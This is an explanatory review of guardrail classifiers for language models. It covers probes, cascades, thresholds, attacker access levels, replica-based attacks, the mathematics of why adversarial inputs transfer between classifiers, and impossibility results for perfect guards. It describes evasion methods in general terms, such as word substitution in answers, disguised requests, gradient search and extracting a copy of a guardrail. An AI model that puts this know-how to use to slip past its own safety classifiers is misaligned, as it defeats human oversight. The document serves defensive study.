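# Adaptive attacks on AI guardrail classifiers and how well they transfer between models

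## Guardrail classifiers and the attackers they are tested against

A guardrail classifier is a model that scores an AI system's input or output for harm and blocks any text that scores above a set threshold. Companies put guardrails around large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini) because people keep finding *jailbreaks*, ways of wording a request that get a model to give help it would normally refuse. In the Google DeepMind paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge that current methods of training a model to refuse are not robust enough by themselves. A guardrail adds a check that does not depend on the main model refusing. But the guardrail is also a machine-learning model with blind spots, so an attacker can search for inputs that it misjudges. The attacker's success depends on how the guardrail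 works and how much of it the attacker can see.

### Two requests on their way through a system

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for help with chemistry homework. The guardrail scores the question before the main model starts answering and gives it, say, 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the question goes through. The guardrail also scores the growing answer as the main model writes it a few words at a time. The score stays low, and the student gets the answer without learning that a check took place.

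Now suppose someone asks the same chatbot how to synthesise a nerve agent. The question scores 0.96, so the system drops it and returns a stock refusal. If the user had disguised the question well enough to score 0.34, it would have reached the main model, which might itself have refused or might have begun to answer. The guardrail could still have cut that answer off midway.

*SoK*, a survey by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), describes a guardrail's check as a function that returns either "allow" or "block". If it returns "block", a safe reply replaces the model's answer. The function can run on the prompt before the main model starts, on the main model's internal state while it computes, or on the finished answer. Checking early saves computation, while checking late gives the function more information but may make the user wait for the answer.

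### What the classifier reads

An *input classifier* reads only the user's message, so it has to infer the purpose of the request from wording that the attacker controls. An *output classifier* reads only the main model's answer. The guardrail in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used both, and its output classifier checked the text as the main model produced it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers got past that pairing by obtaining answers in which innocuous words stood in for dangerous ones. Such an answer looks harmless to anyone who has not read the question. An *exchange classifier* reads the answer together with the question, which makes these substitutions much easier to catch. Anthropic's version scores the prompt first, then keeps scoring after each batch of tokens (the word fragments that LLMs read and write)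 as the answer grows. It cost about 50% more to run than the pair it replaced because it used a larger model to check the answers. Wang and colleagues note that Llama Guard, a guardrail that Meta publishes for anyone to download, also takes the prompt into account when it judges a response.

### Separate models and probes

Many guardrails are themselves LLMs. The developer either trains an existing model further on examples of harmful and harmless text, or gives it a written instruction to judge the text it receives. Every message passes through two models, which could double the running cost if the guardrail were as capable as the model it monitors.

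A *probe* avoids nearly all of that. While an LLM processes text it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token at every layer of the network. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of those numbers and squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations at one token, w and b are weights that the developer fits to labelled examples, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The main model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds only the sum. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

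A probe produces a score at every token, and the system has to combine these scores into one verdict. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks, first averaged the scores over the whole prompt. When the harmful request sat inside a very long prompt full of ordinary code, this probe missed 99% of attacks, because the many harmless tokens diluted the scores of the few suspicious ones. A probe that took the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens missed 3%. Both probes were trained only on short prompts.

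Both companies combine probes with LLM classifiers in a *cascade*. In Anthropic's production system, a probe scores all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The final verdict on that 5.5% weights the two scores almost equally. The Google DeepMind design sets two thresholds on the probe's score. It allows anything below the lower threshold, blocks anything above the upper one, and sends the rest to an LLM, which is roughly 8% of cases at the setting the paper highlights.

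The lightweight first stage of a cascade can raise many false alarms if each one only leads to some extra computation. Misses are a more serious problem, because an exchange that the probe scores low never reaches the better classifier. An attacker may therefore need to beat only the first stage. Cunningham and colleagues clearly had this in mind in an earlier version of their cascade, when they set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks that their own testers had recorded.

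Researchers have not settled whether probes are harder to fool than separate classifier models. Anthropic's public summary of its work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, claims that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. The evidence for this is weak. The probe did almost as well as a separate classifier on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human testers, but recorded attacks cannot show how well it would withstand an attacker who targets it directly. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

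### Where to set the threshold

The classifier supplies a score and the defender has to choose the cut-off. The scores below are invented.

| Request | Score | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | 0.02 | allow | allow | allow |
| Chemistry homework | 0.11 | allow | allow | allow |
| History of the 1995 Tokyo sarin attack | 0.38 | block | allow | allow |
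| Toxicologist's question about antidotes | 0.57 | block | block | allow |
| Nerve-agent synthesis, asked outright | 0.96 | block | block | block |
| The same, lightly disguised | 0.71 | block | block | allow |
| The same, heavily disguised | 0.34 | block | allow | allow |
| **Harmless requests blocked** | | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| **Harmful requests missed** | | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

No threshold classifies every request in this list correctly, because the toxicologist's question scores higher than the heavily disguised harmful request. An attacker tries to lower a harmful request's score. The defender can lower the threshold in response, but the classifier will then block more legitimate questions from people such as toxicologists and historians.

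The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless traffic that a guardrail blocks, and on a busy service very small rates matter. The first Constitutional Classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic, which would come to 3,800 refusals in a million requests. The 2026 version flagged 0.05%, or 500 in a million, over a month in which Cunningham and colleagues ran it silently alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. (Some of those 500 were presumably harmful, so the true false-positive rate may be a little lower.)

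Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, which is reasonable given how rare real attacks are. Wrongly flagging a legitimate question about computer security counted less than half as much as a miss. At this threshold, the probe they selected blocked 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of short, legitimate security questions, and missed 8.6% of straightforward short attacks. A guardrail's false-positive rate therefore depends on what users ask, and a developer who quotes only the rate for ordinary prompts leaves out the higher rate for security questions.

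The *attack success rate* is the share of attempted harmful requests that get past the defence and receive a harmful answer. A guardrail can lower this rate by blocking more requests, including harmless ones, and a guardrail that blocked everything would have a rate of zero. Cunningham and colleagues therefore adjust the classifiers they compare on recorded attacks so that each refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, before they count attacks. Success rates from studies that do not fix the false-positive rate are hard to compare.

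### What attackers know

The standard vocabulary for attackers comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It treats predictive AI, which assigns inputs to classes, separately from generative AI, which produces content. Someone who extracts a nerve-agent recipe from a guarded chatbot has to attack both kinds. Making the guardrail classifier misclassify an input is an *evasion attack*, which the taxonomy lists under predictive AI. The attacker also has to make the chatbot produce what its owner forbids. This is *misuse enablement*, listed under generative AI, and a jailbreak is one way to achieve it.

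NIST's taxonomy classifies attackers by knowledge, from white-box to black-box. Its white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data. The weights matter most for guardrails, so *white-box access* below means that the attacker can read them. An attacker with the weights can compute gradients, which show how the score would respond to small changes in the input and therefore which change to try next. Few real attackers have this much access, but testers assume it to find out how a defence holds up in the worst case.

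An attacker with *black-box access* sees only the system's responses. If the service returns the classifier's score, the attacker can compare the scores of near-identical inputs to estimate the gradient without seeing the weights. If it returns only a yes or a no, the attacker learns which side of the threshold each input falls on, but not how close it is. A chatbot that gives the same stock refusal whether the guardrail or the main model declined reveals even less. Some attackers cannot safely query the target at all and have to prepare their attacks elsewhere. NIST's *gray-box* category covers partial knowledge, such as knowing a classifier's architecture but not its weights.

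Vassilev and colleagues note that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. That figure describes machine-learning classifiers in general and does not necessarily apply to a guarded chatbot. An operator who logs traffic and bans accounts after a handful of blocked requests can make even a few hundred queries hard to complete.

An attacker cannot use a probe's weights without computing the main model's activations, so white-box access to a probe also requires white-box access to the main model.

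### What attackers hold

An attacker who cannot study the defender's guardrail may develop an attack on a *replica*, which is any model used in the guardrail's place. Papers also call it a surrogate, substitute or proxy. The attacker has white-box access to the replica and can query it as often as they like without the defender seeing the queries.

Replicas vary in how closely they match the target guardrail. The attacker has an exact replica whenever a defender deploys a published model such as Llama Guard unchanged. Other replicas only share something with the target, perhaps the same base model or similar training data. For instance, the LLM classifiers in the Google DeepMind study are Gemini 2.5 models with a fixed instruction attached, so anyone with access to those models could make a similar classifier by writing their own instruction, though they would not have the weights. An attacker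 can also train a copy on the guardrail's verdicts, which is called *model extraction*. The copy can be useful without matching the original's weights.

None of this helps the attacker unless the attack also works on the real system. An attack *transfers* when an input developed against one model succeeds against another. This can also happen within a single system. Vassilev and colleagues warn that detection models may have "correlated failures" with the models they monitor, and developers often build a guardrail from the same family as the model behind it. Two guardrails that make the same mistakes also add little to each other, however good each is. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on recorded attacks, the scores of two separate classifiers agreed more closely with each other than the scores of a probe and a classifier did. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks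 than combining the two classifiers.

### Adaptive attacks and universal jailbreaks

An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker designs or adjusts for a particular defence. A fixed attack is one that the tester replays after someone wrote it for another purpose. NIST's taxonomy describes how one research team defeated thirteen published defences by designing attacks for them, and the field has since come to expect such tests of any new defence. Kramár and colleagues use the term more loosely for their "Adaptive Red Teaming" test set, in which an LLM rewrote each attack once, with no feedback from the probe. They had tried a version with feedback and found it not significantly better. Under the stricter definition, their test set is fixed, though difficult.

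A *universal jailbreak* is one method that gets past safeguards for most harmful requests in a domain. Whether the method also works on other models is a separate property, called transfer. Developers worry about universal jailbreaks in particular because someone trying to build something like a chemical weapon needs answers to a long series of questions, and would otherwise have to find a new way past the guardrail for each. Anthropic's testers therefore had to use a single strategy to get detailed answers to eight target questions.

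### Why passing the guardrail is not enough

Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the guardrail returns "allow" and the main model's answer is harmful. They therefore distinguish the attack success rate from the pass rate, which is the share of attacks that the guardrail allows. The two can differ widely. Suppose the guardrail allows 60 of 100 attempts, and the main model declines 25 of those and gives muddled or empty answers to another 20. Only 15 attempts are useful to the attacker, so the pass rate is 60% and the attack success rate is 15%. Studies that test a guardrail without a main model can report only the pass rate, but many of them call it the attack success rate.

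The two conditions are also hard to meet together, because a disguise must be obscure enough to get past the guardrail but clear enough for the main model to work with, and heavy disguises make models perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. The model scored 74.2% in normal use, 49% under one disguising attack and 32.3% under another. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the second attack left the model not far above chance, while the first preserved much more of its ability. Cunningham and colleagues take the gap between the two attacks as a sign that attackers could find disguises that reduce performance even less. Such disguises may be easier to find when the guardrail is much smaller than the model it protects, since the larger model may follow a disguise that the smaller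 one does not.

Deciding whether an answer is harmful also takes judgement. In the Anthropic tests, an LLM drew up a list of points for each question, and an answer counted as harmful if it covered at least half as many of them as an unguarded model's answer did. The threshold of half is a convention, and an answer just below it may still help someone. For recorded attacks, the researchers also counted the defence as successful if the classifier fired at any point while the answer was appearing. They concede that this may understate the attack success rate, because a user whose answer stops midway has already read the first part.

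To succeed, an attack must get past the guardrail and also draw a harmful response from the main model. An attacker with a perfect copy of the guardrail can test the first requirement privately, but must send requests to the real system to test the second, unless they also have a stand-in for the main model.

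## Mathematical analysis of why an input that fools one classifier can fool another

Whether an attack transfers from a replica to the real guardrail depends on how similarly the two classifiers respond to the same change in input. Most of the mathematics comes from earlier work on image recognition and malware detection, and the example of a spam filter is enough to explain it.

### Many small changes to one email

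Suppose a filter describes each email with 1,000 numbers, called features, such as how often each of 1,000 words appears. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds everything up:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ + b

An email that scores above zero goes to the spam folder. Words like "prize" have positive weights and words like "agenda" have negative ones. Suppose every weight has a magnitude of 0.01 and a spammer's email scores 0.8.

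If the spammer changed only one feature, they would have to move it by more than 80 to get the score below zero, which would make the email very strange. They could instead change all 1,000 features slightly, lowering those with positive weights by 0.1 and raising those with negative weights by 0.1. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so together they lower it by 1. The email now scores −0.2 and reaches the inbox.

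If the spammer instead moved every feature by 0.1 up or down at random, most of the changes would cancel out and the score would typically move by only about 0.03. A classifier can therefore handle typos and odd phrasing well but still fail against someone who knows its weights and uses them to choose the direction of each change.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in general form in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. (An *adversarial example* is an input altered, usually slightly, to make a classifier get it wrong.) If an attacker can move each of n features by ε, and the weights have an average size of m, the score can move by εmn. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Moving each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although people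 can still read digits altered by that much.

A classifier with more features is not necessarily easier to fool, although the formula seems to imply that it is. A filter with 10,000 features would let the spammer shift the score by 10 instead of 1, but if typical spam then scored 8 instead of 0.8, the spammer would be no better off. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that adversarial examples exist when the boundary between the classes lies close to the data, however many dimensions there are. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) likewise points to experiments in which linear classifiers did not always suffer from adversarial examples.

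For a linear filter, the distance from an email to the boundary is its score divided by the *norm* of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) concludes that small adversarial changes are possible when the score is small compared with the norm. In the example, the norm is about 0.32, so the distance is 0.8 / 0.32, or about 2.5. The spammer's 1,000 changes of 0.1 have a combined length of about 3.2, which is enough to cross the boundary. No change shorter than 2.5 could have worked. A proof that no change below a given size can alter a classifier's decision on an input is called certified robustness.

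### What a gradient adds

A linear filter gives each word the same weight in every email. In a neural network, the effect of one word depends on the others, so no fixed list of word weights describes the network.

Suppose a filter scores an email by multiplying the number of times "prize" appears by the number of times "claim" appears. An email with four uses of "prize" and one of "claim" scores 4. If the spammer could lower the "claim" count by 0.1, the score would fall by 0.4, but lowering the "prize" count by 0.1 would reduce it by only 0.1. For an email with one use of "prize" and four of "claim", lowering the "prize" count by 0.1 would reduce the score by 0.4, and lowering the "claim" count by the same amount would reduce it by only 0.1.

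The *gradient* is the list of these slopes at one particular input. Close to that input, the network behaves almost like a linear filter with the gradient as its weights:

change in score ≈ gradient · change in input

The gradient gives the slope for every feature in one calculation. An attacker with white-box access can compute it, take a short step against it, and compute it again at the new point.

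Goodfellow and colleagues found that a single step was often enough. On MNIST, it made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They took this as evidence that neural networks are much more linear than people had assumed, partly because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. They also argued that a neural network, unlike a linear classifier, can in principle learn a function that stays flat around each training example and so resists small changes.

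Some guardrails use linear probes, which fall between these two cases. A probe is linear in the main model's activations, but the attacker controls only the words, so the relevant gradient passes back through the main model and changes from one prompt to the next.

### Why text is harder to attack than images

An attacker can change a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51, but cannot use the word "prize" 2.1 times in an email. Language models convert each token into a list of numbers, so a gradient exists, but a small step along it usually lands on a point that matches no token. The attacker has to switch to a real token, which may be so far away that the gradient no longer predicts how the score will change.

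Suppose the spam filter records only whether each word is present. Adding or deleting a word now changes one feature by 1 and the score by 0.01, so lowering the score by 1 takes 100 changes. The total amount of change is the same as before (100 features moved by 1 instead of 1,000 moved by 0.1), but a reader would almost certainly notice 100 added or deleted words. Real filters have unequal weights, which helps the spammer. If ten words had weights of 0.1 each, changing those ten would lower the score by 1.

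The text must also keep its meaning. A spammer can get an email past a filter by deleting every mention of a prize, but the email then no longer advertises the prize. In an attack on a guarded chatbot, the altered prompt must still convey the request to the main model. Text attacks on guardrails are easier than the classic attacks on images in one respect. Researchers usually required an altered image to look normal to a person, but a prompt can look as odd as the attacker likes if no person reads it before the model answers.

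Malware detection is a closer parallel to guardrail classification than image recognition is. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) attacked classifiers that detected Android malware from 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether an app asks for a certain permission. They let the attacker add up to 30 features but remove none, so that the malware would still work. They fixed the classifiers' false-positive rate at 0.5%.

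The best-known way of using gradients on text is greedy coordinate gradient search, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. They reported that jailbreaks they found using the weights of open language models also worked on some closed commercial models.

### From the replica to the target

Now suppose the spammer cannot see the target filter's weights and works on a replica. Call the target's gradient g and the replica's gradient r. (For linear filters, these are just the two lists of weights.) The spammer moves the email a distance e in the direction that lowers the replica's score fastest. The change to the email is

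−e × r / ‖r‖

where ‖r‖ is the norm of r. Dividing by the norm makes the step exactly e long, however large the replica's weights are. To find out what this does to the target, take the dot product with g:

change in target's score = −e × (g · r) / ‖r‖ = −e × ‖g‖ × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients. The last step holds because the dot product of two vectors equals the product of their norms and the cosine of the angle between them.

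The email gets through if the score falls by more than the *margin*, the amount by which it exceeded the threshold. The spammer therefore needs a step longer than

margin / (‖g‖ × cos θ)

If the target's gradient has a norm of 2 and the email is over the threshold by 1, the results are as follows.

| Cosine | Angle | Step needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 84° | 5 |
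| 0 | 90° | no step works |
| Below 0 | over 90° | the score rises |

At a cosine of 1 the replica is as useful as the target's own weights. At 0.5 the spammer has to change the email twice as much, and at 0.1 ten times as much.

A two-word example shows how the cosine can be high or low. Suppose the target gives "prize" a weight of 1.2 and "unsubscribe" a weight of 1.6, so its norm is 2. A replica with those weights swapped has a cosine of 0.96 with the target, so a step of 0.52 is enough. Another replica gives "prize" a weight of 1.6 but "unsubscribe" a weight of −1.2, because its training data contained many legitimate newsletters. Its cosine with the target is 0. An attacker who follows this replica's gradient uses "prize" less and "unsubscribe" more, and the two changes cancel out in the target's score.

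With 1,000 features, a cosine of 0.1 is well above chance. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.03, which would require a step of about 16. Even a modest cosine therefore suggests that the two classifiers have learned something in common.

Demontis and colleagues derived this formula for a classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong it is, instead of its score. The formula implies that an attacker who stops as soon as the replica is fooled will often stop too early to fool the target. Demontis and colleagues therefore used attacks that push the replica well past its threshold, because these transfer better. But longer steps do more damage to the email and make the formula less reliable, since it treats the target as linear. The attacker also cannot work out the right step length in advance, because calculating the cosine requires the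 target's gradient.

Transfer can also be easier from one classifier to another than in reverse, because the formula uses the target's norm and margin, which can differ between the two. The cosine is the same in both directions.

According to the formula, a replica can never be more useful to an attacker than the target itself, but this holds only while the target is close to linear. Demontis and colleagues note that attackers have sometimes done better by working on a smooth replica than by attacking the target directly, because a jagged target can trap a gradient search in a local optimum. A white-box test is therefore not always the worst case, though testers treat it as one.

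### Why the gradients of separate classifiers line up

Any accurate linear spam filter, whoever trained it, must score spam higher than legitimate mail on average. Its weights therefore point at least partly in the direction from the average legitimate email to the average spam email.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, tested how much an attacker could do with this direction alone. They shifted images of 3s towards the average 7, and 7s towards the average 3. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39%, and a simple neural network's from 99.3% to 43%. The accuracy of a convolutional network, a type designed for images, fell less, from 99.9% to 76%. The attacker needed examples of both classes but did not need a replica of the classifier.

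This does not guarantee that one filter's gradient will work on another. The linear classifier's weights had a cosine of 0.55 with the direction between the averages, an angle of about 57°. Two filters that are each 57° from the same direction can be as much as 114° apart, in which case a step along one filter's gradient that lowers its score would raise the other's. Something more is needed to explain when gradients align well.

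#### Shared features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that classifiers learn the same fragile patterns because those patterns predict the right answer. Suppose the label y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. A feature f is *useful* if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is *robust* if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. A useful feature that fails this test is *non-robust*.

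Suppose a popular bulk-mailing program leaves an unusual pattern of line breaks, which appears in 90% of spam and 10% of legitimate email. Let y be +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate email, and let f be +1 when the pattern is present and −1 when it is absent. The average of y × f is then 0.8, so the pattern is very useful. But if anyone can add or remove line breaks, the worst-case average is −1. Ordinary training optimizes a filter only for accuracy, so the filter will still use the pattern. Any other filter trained on similar mail will probably use it too, and a spammer who removes the pattern will get past both.

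Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each picture very slightly until a standard network assigned it to a different class, and then relabelled it as that class. The labels therefore looked wrong to a person. For example, a picture of a dog that the network misclassified as a cat was labelled "cat". Yet a fresh network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, when guessing would give 10%. In a stricter version, all pictures from a given class received the same wrong label, which made their visible content misleading. The fresh network still classified 43.7% correctly. The slight alterations must have carried information about the classes.

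To connect this with transfer, the researchers trained five types of network on the stricter set. The types that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made on the original network. The explanation predicts this result, but the test covered only five networks, all of them image classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that some adversarial examples have other causes. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed examples that do not transfer and found that a network could not learn to classify well from them. That fits the idea that examples transfer when they exploit features that both classifiers use.

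#### Overlapping regions

An attacker does not need to follow the gradient exactly, since any direction that has a positive cosine with the gradient will work if the step is long enough. Tramèr and colleagues proved that the largest number of mutually perpendicular directions whose cosine with the gradient is at least α is 1/α², rounded down, or the number of features if that is smaller.

With a norm of 2 and a margin of 1, the shortest successful step is 0.5, and an attacker limited to that length has only one direction that works. If the limit is 2.5, five times as long, any direction whose cosine with the first is at least 0.2 works, and 25 such directions can be perpendicular to each other. Having more directions makes it more likely that some of them also work on a second classifier.

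On one simple MNIST network, the researchers found an average of 44 perpendicular directions in which changing an input fooled the network, and 25 of these also fooled a second, deeper network. With two convolutional networks, they found 15 such directions on the first, and only about 2 of them also fooled the second.

*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) uses the figure of 25 to argue that testing a system against every attack that might transfer to it may be infeasible. That conclusion is plausible even without the figure, because nobody can list every replica an attacker might build. But the figure describes two small digit classifiers, and the much lower number for convolutional networks suggests that it varies between models, so it can't be assumed to hold for guardrails.

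The same researchers measured the distance between different classifiers' boundaries. An MNIST image moved in an adversarial direction reached the first network's boundary after an average distance of 1.64, and the second network's boundary was only about 0.32 from that point. An attacker who overshot by about 20% would therefore usually fool both. Training the second network on adversarial examples to make it more robust increased the gap to 0.63, which was still far too small to stop attacks of length 5.

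They also built a case in which transfer fails. They started with a linear and a quadratic classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s. Attacks transferred between the two more than 60% of the time. Then they coloured two pixels in the centre of every image so that their values had the same sign in a 7 and opposite signs in a 3. The quadratic classifier multiplies pairs of pixels, so it could detect this pattern and came to rely on it, while the linear classifier could not detect it. Both remained easy to fool, but an attack on one no longer worked on the other, and fooling both required combining the two attacks.

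This artificial example proves that two accurate but fragile classifiers need not share their weaknesses if they rely on different features. A defender could in principle use this to stop transferred attacks, but as Tramèr and colleagues point out, it would not help against an attacker who extracts a close copy of the target. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that the general finding that decision boundaries lie close together agrees with independent work on transfer between image classifiers.

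#### Simple and complex models

Demontis and colleagues studied how the complexity of each model affects transfer. They trained a low-complexity and a high-complexity version of several types of classifier, mostly by changing how strongly training penalised large weights. In their first case study, the classifiers distinguished handwritten 8s from 9s. The target and the replica learned from separate sets of 5,900 images each, and training the replica involved no queries to the target.

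The simpler version of each type was harder to fool because its gradients were smaller, as the formula predicts. Simpler versions also made better replicas on average. A complex model fits quirks of its own training data, which affect its gradient and which a model trained on different data will not share. A simpler model mainly learns the broad trend, which other models also learn. The replicas worked about as well when the researchers trained them on only a fifth of the data, so an attacker may not need much data.

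The researchers then calculated the cosine between the gradients of each pair of classifiers. Pairs with higher cosines produced more similar attacks, and attacks made using the replica came closer to matching the success of direct attacks. The correlations were statistically significant, and the malware tests confirmed the main findings. This is probably the best evidence that the cosine formula works outside the linear case. The malware result suggests that it can also hold when features are discrete and the altered input must keep working.

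Random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees, were easy to fool in the digit tests but much more robust in the malware tests. An attack on an image changes nearly every pixel and so affects nearly every tree, while an attack that adds a few features to an app leaves most trees unaffected. Since text attacks also change a limited number of discrete items, results from images may not carry over to text for every kind of classifier.

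The three accounts fit together fairly well. If two classifiers rely on the same features, their gradients will point in similar directions, and the regions where attacks succeed will overlap. A classifier's complexity affects how much of its gradient comes from shared features and how much from chance differences in training.

### Evidence from language models

All of this work used models that are tiny by current standards and do not process language. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open-weight language models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. It found that the more similarly two models represented ordinary prompts internally, the more likely they were to be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. No pair with very similar representations showed low transfer.

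This supports the general idea that shared features cause transfer, but it does not test the formula, because similar representations are not the same as aligned gradients. Some pairs with dissimilar representations also had high transfer for strong jailbreaks, so similarity does not fully explain transfer. A defender who picks a guardrail from an unrelated model family can expect some benefit on average but has no guarantee.

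The models in that study were also chatbots, not guardrails. The theory describes attacks that move a single score past a threshold, so it may well fit guardrails better than chatbots. But it cannot determine the cosine between a particular replica and a particular guardrail, so only experiments can show how often attacks transfer.

### Limits on perfect defence

Closing every gap would make even the best replica useless to an attacker, but this is impossible according to a proof by Apostol Vassilev, lead author of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, that *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026. NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, which announced the result in June, describes it as showing that for any finite set of guardrails, there will always be a prompt that defeats them.

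In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved.

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a large number n and consider the statement "no program of n bits or fewer prints this prompt". There are only finitely many programs that short, and each prints at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
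3. Suppose a checker could prove the statement for one of them. Then a program could go through all the prompts and all the possible proofs in order of length, stop at the first proof that the checker accepts, and print the prompt.
4. That program would be short. The only part that depends on n is the number n itself, and writing down a million takes only 20 bits. If the rest of the program took 10,000 bits, a program of 10,020 bits would print a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million.
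5. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot prove the statement for any of these prompts, although it is true of infinitely many.

The proof as it stands does not support the manuscript's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statements are about the length of computer programs, and a guardrail can decide whether to block a prompt without proving anything of that kind. A guardrail that blocks every message would be useless, but no prompt would get past it, even though Vassilev's theorem applies to it as it does to any other guardrail.

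Vassilev extends the theorem to real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. One branch of the proof covers the case in which every forbidden prompt has a short program. The statement about program length is then false, so a checker's failure to prove it is not an error. Vassilev nevertheless counts the theorem as satisfied.

Vassilev's informal argument is more convincing. Guardrails have to interpret language, which is ambiguous, and people can disguise a request in an enormous number of ways. Few people who work on guardrails would disagree with this observation, but it is not a theorem.

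#### A more careful impossibility result

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail &amp; No Perfect Guard*, require a perfect guard to block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one, so blocking everything is not enough. They prove that if a model can produce any finite string, a perfect guard exists exactly when the policy is *decidable*, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether an output breaks the policy.

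A perfect guard exists exactly when some algorithm can decide the policy, because running a perfect guard decides the policy, and a defender can use any algorithm that decides the policy as the guard.

A guard can always check an output against a list of banned phrases, but a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run is undecidable. A program might compute for an arbitrarily long time before doing the harm, and no algorithm can always tell whether it eventually will. Any guard enforcing an undecidable policy is wrong about infinitely many outputs, and one that lets nothing forbidden through must block infinitely many permitted outputs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar result for AI agents that run programs, and adds that no finite blacklist can cover all dangerous programs.

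Real systems limit the length of their outputs, which changes the result. There are then only finitely many possible outputs, so a table could in principle list the right verdict for each, and a perfect guard exists for any fixed policy. Nobody could write out the table, and for an undecidable policy no general procedure can produce a correct guard from the length limit alone. But the obstacle for real systems is then the amount of computation required, not logical impossibility. Amer and colleagues cite Ball and colleagues, who show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there may be no efficient filter even where a perfect one exists.

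#### What existence leaves out

Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, some guard blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks only an arbitrarily small share of ordinary outputs, though such a guard may be hard to find. An impossibility theorem therefore doesn't set a minimum error rate for normal traffic, because even infinitely many errors can be rare.

A low error rate on normal traffic gives little protection against someone who searches for the errors. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss per use is at least the share of uses that come from an attacker, times the attacker's chance of success, times the loss from each success. Suppose one use in 100,000 is an attack, 10% of attacks succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected loss is then at least $1 per use, even if the guardrail almost never makes a mistake with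 ordinary users. All three numbers have to come from evidence, because the theorem does not supply them.

The attacker's chance of success depends on how hard it is to find an input that works, and a proof that one exists doesn't show this. In the linear spam filter, the same pattern of 1,000 small changes lowers the score by the full amount of 1, whatever the spammer knows about the filter. A spammer who can read the weights finds the pattern immediately. One who sees only the exact score can test each feature in turn and find it in about 1,000 queries. One who has to guess all 1,000 directions blindly has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits.

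Vassilev draws a similar practical conclusion. The proof does not show attackers how to find a prompt that works, and in NIST's announcement he says that defenders should aim to make new exploits require more resources than attackers have. He recommends that defenders keep searching for new attacks, update guardrails regularly, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This advice is sensible even if the theorem proves less than the announcement claims, but it works less well against an attacker who can do most of the searching on a good replica of the guardrail.

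## Laboratory tests of guardrails with fixed and with adaptive attacks

Laboratory tests measure how well a particular guardrail resists attacks. In a fixed test, researchers send the guardrail a prepared set of disguised harmful prompts, each only once, and count how many it misses. In an adaptive test, they usually keep revising a prompt based on the results of earlier attempts until it succeeds or the budget runs out.

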